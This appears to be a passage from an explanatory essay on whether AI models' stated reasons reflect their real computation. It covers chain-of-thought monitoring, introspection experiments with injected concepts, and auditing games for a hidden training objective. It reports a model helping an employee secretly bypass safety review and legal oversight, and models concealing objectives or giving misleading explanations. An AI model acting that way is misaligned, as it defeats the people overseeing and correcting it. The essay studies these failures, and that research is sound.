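Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that a model's chain of thought can help people catch bad behaviour even if it doesn't reflect everything the network does. Chains of thought may be getting less useful for this. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra as reporting "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor its chain of thought.

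### Explanations that make predictions

Hint experiments check only for the factor the experimenter planted. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) starts from behaviour that nobody planned and tests explanations by checking their predictions.

When the model Gemma 3 27B explained a program containing a function named randomNum(max, min), it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The parameter names "max" and "min" may have caused this mistake, in which case neutral names should prevent it. The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 runs with the original names and in 1 of 30 after an automated investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

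The investigator, usually another language model, runs between 5 and 15 such experiments on each puzzling behaviour, and a separate judge reviews the evidence. This process has produced thousands of explanations. In one case, a model helped an employee secretly get round safety review and legal oversight, and the investigator traced this to a line in the model's instructions to be "direct, honest, and bold".

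That line doesn't seem to be the model's reason, since being bold is no argument for avoiding a safety review. In Knobe and Malle's terms, it probably belongs to the causal history. But anyone deciding whether to trust the model would want to know about it, and the model would be unlikely to mention it when asked why it helped. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of their own explanations to be partly wrong or to miss something important, so they treat only the measured results of the edits as established.

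They also trained models to predict their own behaviour. A model sees one of its own answers and must predict whether a given change to the prompt would have changed it. With training, models got better at this on new behaviours, on prompts from a different source and on planted hints. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words gave mixed results. So a model can learn to answer "would you still have picked Mrs Adams if her name had come second?" more accurately without becoming reliably better at answering "why did you pick her?" The first question may be the better one to ask, but someone must first think that the order of the names might matter.

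### Looking inside the network

Researchers who can inspect a model's internal computation can sometimes find a step that its written reasoning leaves out. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes a model that was given a maths problem and a hint that the answer was 4. Its written solution looked like an ordinary calculation, but tracing the internal computation showed that the model had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because it would lead to 4. Models also make mistakes in their written steps and still reach the right answer, which means that some of the computation happened outside those steps.

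For moral reasoning, the evidence from inside is much thinner. Huang and colleagues, who found that models switch between moral theories as they reason, also looked for those theories in the activations of two models. Activations are the numbers that each layer of a network passes on to the next. At the end of every reasoning step, the researchers took the 8,192 activations h from one layer and fed them to a small program called a probe:

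predicted mix of theories = softmax(Wh + b)

W and b are numbers that the probe learns from examples. The softmax function turns the result into five shares, one for each moral theory, that add up to 1. A prediction might be 40% duty, 30% consequences and 30% spread over the other three.

The best probes had errors 22% lower for Llama 3.3 70B, and 17% lower for Qwen2.5 72B, than a guess based only on which step the model had reached. The improvement is real but modest, and it is weaker evidence than it seems because the correct mix came from another model's reading of the text that the first model had just written. A network that has just produced a sentence about duty should contain some trace of duty, so finding that trace doesn't show that duty affected the verdict.

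Intervening in a model's reasoning could show whether its stated theory is the real basis for its verdict. Huang and colleagues tried this with steering, which adds numbers to a model's activations while it reasons. They derived the numbers from the difference between reasoning that kept to one theory and reasoning that drifted. Without steering, answers that kept to one theory were slightly more accurate in both models. With steering, this advantage rose from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points in Qwen but fell from 1.3 to −0.2 in Llama. Only the steered models were compressed, so compression may account for part of the change. The effect on the link between theory and verdict is too erratic to show which theory, if any, determined the verdicts.

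In a simpler and more revealing experiment in the same paper, the researchers tried to talk the models out of 40 verdicts and counted how often a model said it had changed or modified its position. An appeal to authority, claiming that somebody important disagreed, succeeded 95% of the time when the reasoning had kept to one theory and 100% of the time when it had drifted between theories. Arguments about consequences succeeded 40% and 80% of the time, respectively. Keeping to one theory seems to have offered some protection against arguments, but the models changed or modified nearly all their verdicts after an appeal to authority, whatever reasons they had given.

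### Asking about a planted thought

A model might be able to observe some of its own processing and report it. Ordinary conversation can't show whether it does, because a model has read many human descriptions of inner life and can imitate them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* avoids this problem by inserting a known state into the network and asking the model about it.

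To plant the idea of poetry, the researchers record the network's activations when someone asks about poetry and subtract the average for other words:

poetry = activations for "poetry" − average activations for other words

They add the difference to the activations during an unrelated conversation and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. The model has to say yes before it mentions poetry, since otherwise it might have inferred the answer from what it had written. It also has to name the concept correctly.

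With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. None of the publicly released Claude models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection, although some versions trained to avoid refusing requests gave many. Injecting a concept didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often to unrelated questions, so the injections weren't just making it agreeable. In one failed attempt, after an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

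In another experiment, which bears more directly on reasons, researchers inserted a word such as "bread" into the answers of Claude models. The models usually reported that they had not intended the word. But if the researchers also planted the concept of bread in the model's activations from before that point, the model reported that the word was intentional. Its report therefore depended on its earlier processing, and not only on how odd the word looked. The experiment also shows that such reports can be wrong, since the researchers had inserted the word in both cases.

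Researchers have since found similar abilities in open models, but the evidence that these models can identify what they detect is weaker. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Qwen and Llama models gave no false alarms in 30 and 50 trials, but they often detected an injection and then named the wrong concept, with apples a frequent guess. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B detected 38.2% of injections on average across 500 concepts. It detected 55 of the concepts, such as garlic and scorpions, at least 90% of the time, and never detected 63 others, including irony and pillows. Even for the concepts it detected most reliably, it named the right one only about two-thirds of the time.

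This pattern suggests that models may notice that something is unusual and then guess what it is. *Latent Introspection* (2026) mentions an argument to that effect, that models can't reliably distinguish interference with their activations from a comparable manipulation of the text they read.

The same paper cites an experiment in which suppressing a model's tendency to refuse raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%. The model apparently had information that its training discouraged it from reporting. But false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%, which matters if the thing to detect is rare. If a hidden influence affected 100 of 10,000 answers, the model would correctly report about 64 of them and raise about 723 false alarms, so more than nine in ten of its reports would be wrong.

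This still doesn't show why a model recommended Mrs Adams. A more direct test would be to plant a preference for whichever patient comes first on the list, let the model choose, and then ask it what decided the choice. If its answer cited the list order when the preference was present and not otherwise, its explanations would deserve more trust than they do now.

### Searching for a hidden objective

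Unlike a planted word, which lasts for one conversation, an objective that a model acquired in training could shape everything it does. The model might also have learned not to mention that objective. Researchers study this with auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a secret objective and another tries to discover it.

In a 2025 experiment, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed the scoring system in its training would reward. Four teams who didn't know this investigated the model. The three that could examine its parameters and training data worked out its objective. The fourth team failed. It could only talk to the model, which is usually all a company's customers can do.

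Success in a game may not carry over to ordinary models. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that had helped in such games, each of which reads a network's activations and describes what they seem to represent. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a record of another model's behaviour and asked it to judge whether a particular change to the prompt would alter that behaviour. Opus did no better with any of the tools than with the record alone, and neither did GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

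The tools' descriptions usually covered both the detail in question and the behaviour. The researchers checked only one tool's output for statements that one caused the other, and for edits that did change the behaviour, it included such a statement just 0.6% of the time. Knowing that a network represents both "listed first" and "Mrs Adams" doesn't show that the order decided the choice. A secret aim may be easier to find because researchers have only just trained it in, and such narrow training may leave unusually clear traces.

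Audits need to measure their false-alarm rates as much as introspection experiments do. A team that expects a hidden objective may find a plausible one in any model, because most behaviour is consistent with several objectives. Including some models without a hidden objective would show how often this happens.

### People misreport their reasons too

People would fail many of these tests too. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of several identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave the position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. This closely resembles what Turpin and colleagues found when they put the right answers first.

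The case of the bread has a human counterpart. In a Swedish experiment from 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. The researchers then used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, and asked them to explain their choice. Most didn't notice the switch, and many gave reasons for preferring a face they had turned down.

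These results make it unreasonable to conclude from a false explanation alone that a model is lying or has no reasons, since the shoppers gave false explanations without lying. It would also be odd to require a machine to name every influence on its answer when no nurse could do so.

But the comparison is imperfect. Nisbett and Wilson asked people directly about the position of the stockings, while most hint experiments only check whether a model mentions the hint unprompted. Models might do better if asked. On the other hand, the position of a pair of stockings is a subtle influence. Someone who changes an exam answer because a professor recommended another one can presumably say so, and by the strict count Young's models failed to do this nearly half the time. Giving people the same questions and hints would show whether the models are worse, and by how much.

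People also have long experience of one another's excuses. A ward manager knows that a nurse may favour a patient who reminds him of his mother, and she can ask a second nurse who doesn't share that bias. A hospital that consults the same model on every ward gets the same bias each time, with an equally convincing explanation, and it can't check the model by asking a second copy.

A model is much easier to test this way than a person. In an afternoon, a hospital could have a model assign the same bed a hundred times, with the names in a different order each time and no memory of its earlier decisions. A nurse couldn't do that. The hospital would learn more about why Mrs Adams got the bed from these results than from the model's explanation.
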